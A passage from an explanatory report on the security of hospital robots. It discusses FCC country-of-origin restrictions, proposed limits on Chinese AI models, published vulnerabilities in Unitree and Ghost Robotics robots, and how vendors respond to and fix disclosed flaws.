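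The FCC's test is based on the origin of the robot and its parts, not its AI. A free model from China adds nothing to the cost of the parts, so it would not count towards the 65% test. In November, the chairmen of two House committees recommended restrictions on the models themselves, though these are not law. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported for The Record that the chairmen want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and that they want a standard list of the AI models in a product.

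In a joint report with another committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models are harder to trace than equipment. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The hospital's vision model could have such a history without the vendor knowing, which is another reason to record who trained the original model.

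### Does the country of origin show whether a robot is secure?

The best argument for restricting robots by origin is that a hospital can test a robot today but can't test the firmware that the vendor will sign in five years. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so even an honest Chinese vendor with excellent engineers could receive an order it can't refuse. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) quotes the government's security finding that hostile parties could use foreign-made robots for surveillance or "remotely commandeer the robots".

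The finding also cites the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots and the tunnel in its Go1 as evidence, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). These cases are weaker support for the restriction because they could have resulted from carelessness. Representative John Moolenaar, who sponsors the GUARD Act, told Axios that the tunnel was an "intentional and dangerous breach", but the researchers who found it couldn't tell whether it was deliberate.

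Some robots made elsewhere are also carelessly designed. Ghost Robotics, based in Philadelphia, makes the Vision 60, a robot dog for armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one critical flaw and two high-severity ones. An attacker could imitate the robot's controller and take full control because the connection was neither encrypted nor authenticated. The robot also gave network access to anything plugged into its ports, and its app contained passwords for the robot.

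The FCC's rule would allow a new robot with these flaws if it met the domestic production test, while a well-secured new robot from Germany would need an exemption. Unitree's existing robots also remain on sale. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company's main products are still authorised, and cites Chinese analysts who expect the restriction to slow American robotics research. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so the forecast comes from an interested party.

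The two sides are partly arguing about different risks, so the Vision 60 flaws are no reason to dismiss the worry about government orders. A ban on foreign robots also would not fix a missing login. Government orders are less of a worry with a downloaded model, because its developer can't change the hospital's copy later.

The hospital should record which governments could give orders to each supplier that can change or command the robots, including the cloud provider and the AI company. This record may justify stricter limits on updates and connections, or a decision not to buy. The hospital should still run the same tests on a robot from a friendly country.

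### What happens after someone reports a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. A deadline gives the vendor a reason to act. The robot security company Alias Robotics adopted a 90-day deadline for its own disclosures in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*. If tokay0 had applied that deadline to the Shark flaw, it would have expired on 30 May, seven weeks before SharkNinja's fix.

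Unitree responded very differently to reported flaws in 2025 and 2026. The researchers who found the Bluetooth flaw published it in 2025, at least 16 weeks after first contacting Unitree, which had stopped replying. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that the company had ignored earlier reports too. In 2026, Unitree fixed the cloud part of the G1 attack before Laflamme published, and new firmware followed five days afterwards. Laflamme praised the security team's speed and received $6,700 in rewards, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

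When The Hacker News covered the attack in August 2026, nobody had verified which firmware versions contained Unitree's fix, so owners had no confirmed version to check for. A good notice to customers should give the exact version and a way to confirm that the robot is running it. One quick response is too little evidence that Unitree will handle the next report equally well.

Both public advisories on the Vision 60 state that no solution had been reported for its flaws. The second, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), was published in July and adds three high-severity flaws to those from the previous October. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras and steer it without logging in. Someone with a modified app could join the operator's session unnoticed, and an attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and stop them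 from regaining control. Ghost Robotics may have fixed some of the flaws since, but an owner who relied on the advisories would not know which update to install.

Many other robot flaws have no confirmed fix either. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 127 of the 255 records about robots (49.8%) in the Robotic Hacking Community's December 2026 database had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software.

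The gap is large, but it doesn't mean that half of all robot flaws remain open, because a vendor may fix a flaw without announcing it, especially on its own servers. The difference could be partly because much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a fix in the code, whereas robot firmware is usually closed. Robot makers also have to test updates on moving machines, and some have shut down or ended support. The percentages don't show how long the fixes took or how many owners installed them.

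Without a public record, the hospital can't tell whether the vendor fixed a flaw silently or didn't fix it. For every flaw that matches its inventory, the hospital should ask the vendor for the fixed version number and repeat the relevant test on its own robot. If there is no fix, the hospital can block the affected connection, turn off the function or take the robots out of service, and the contract should make the vendor bear the cost.

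Warnings can also fail to reach the people who own the robots. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to contact Nottinghamshire Police in England, who were testing a Unitree Go2, to warn them about the Bluetooth flaw before he published it, but they didn't respond. The hospital should publish an address for security reports and have someone check it every day, even after the person who bought the robots has left.
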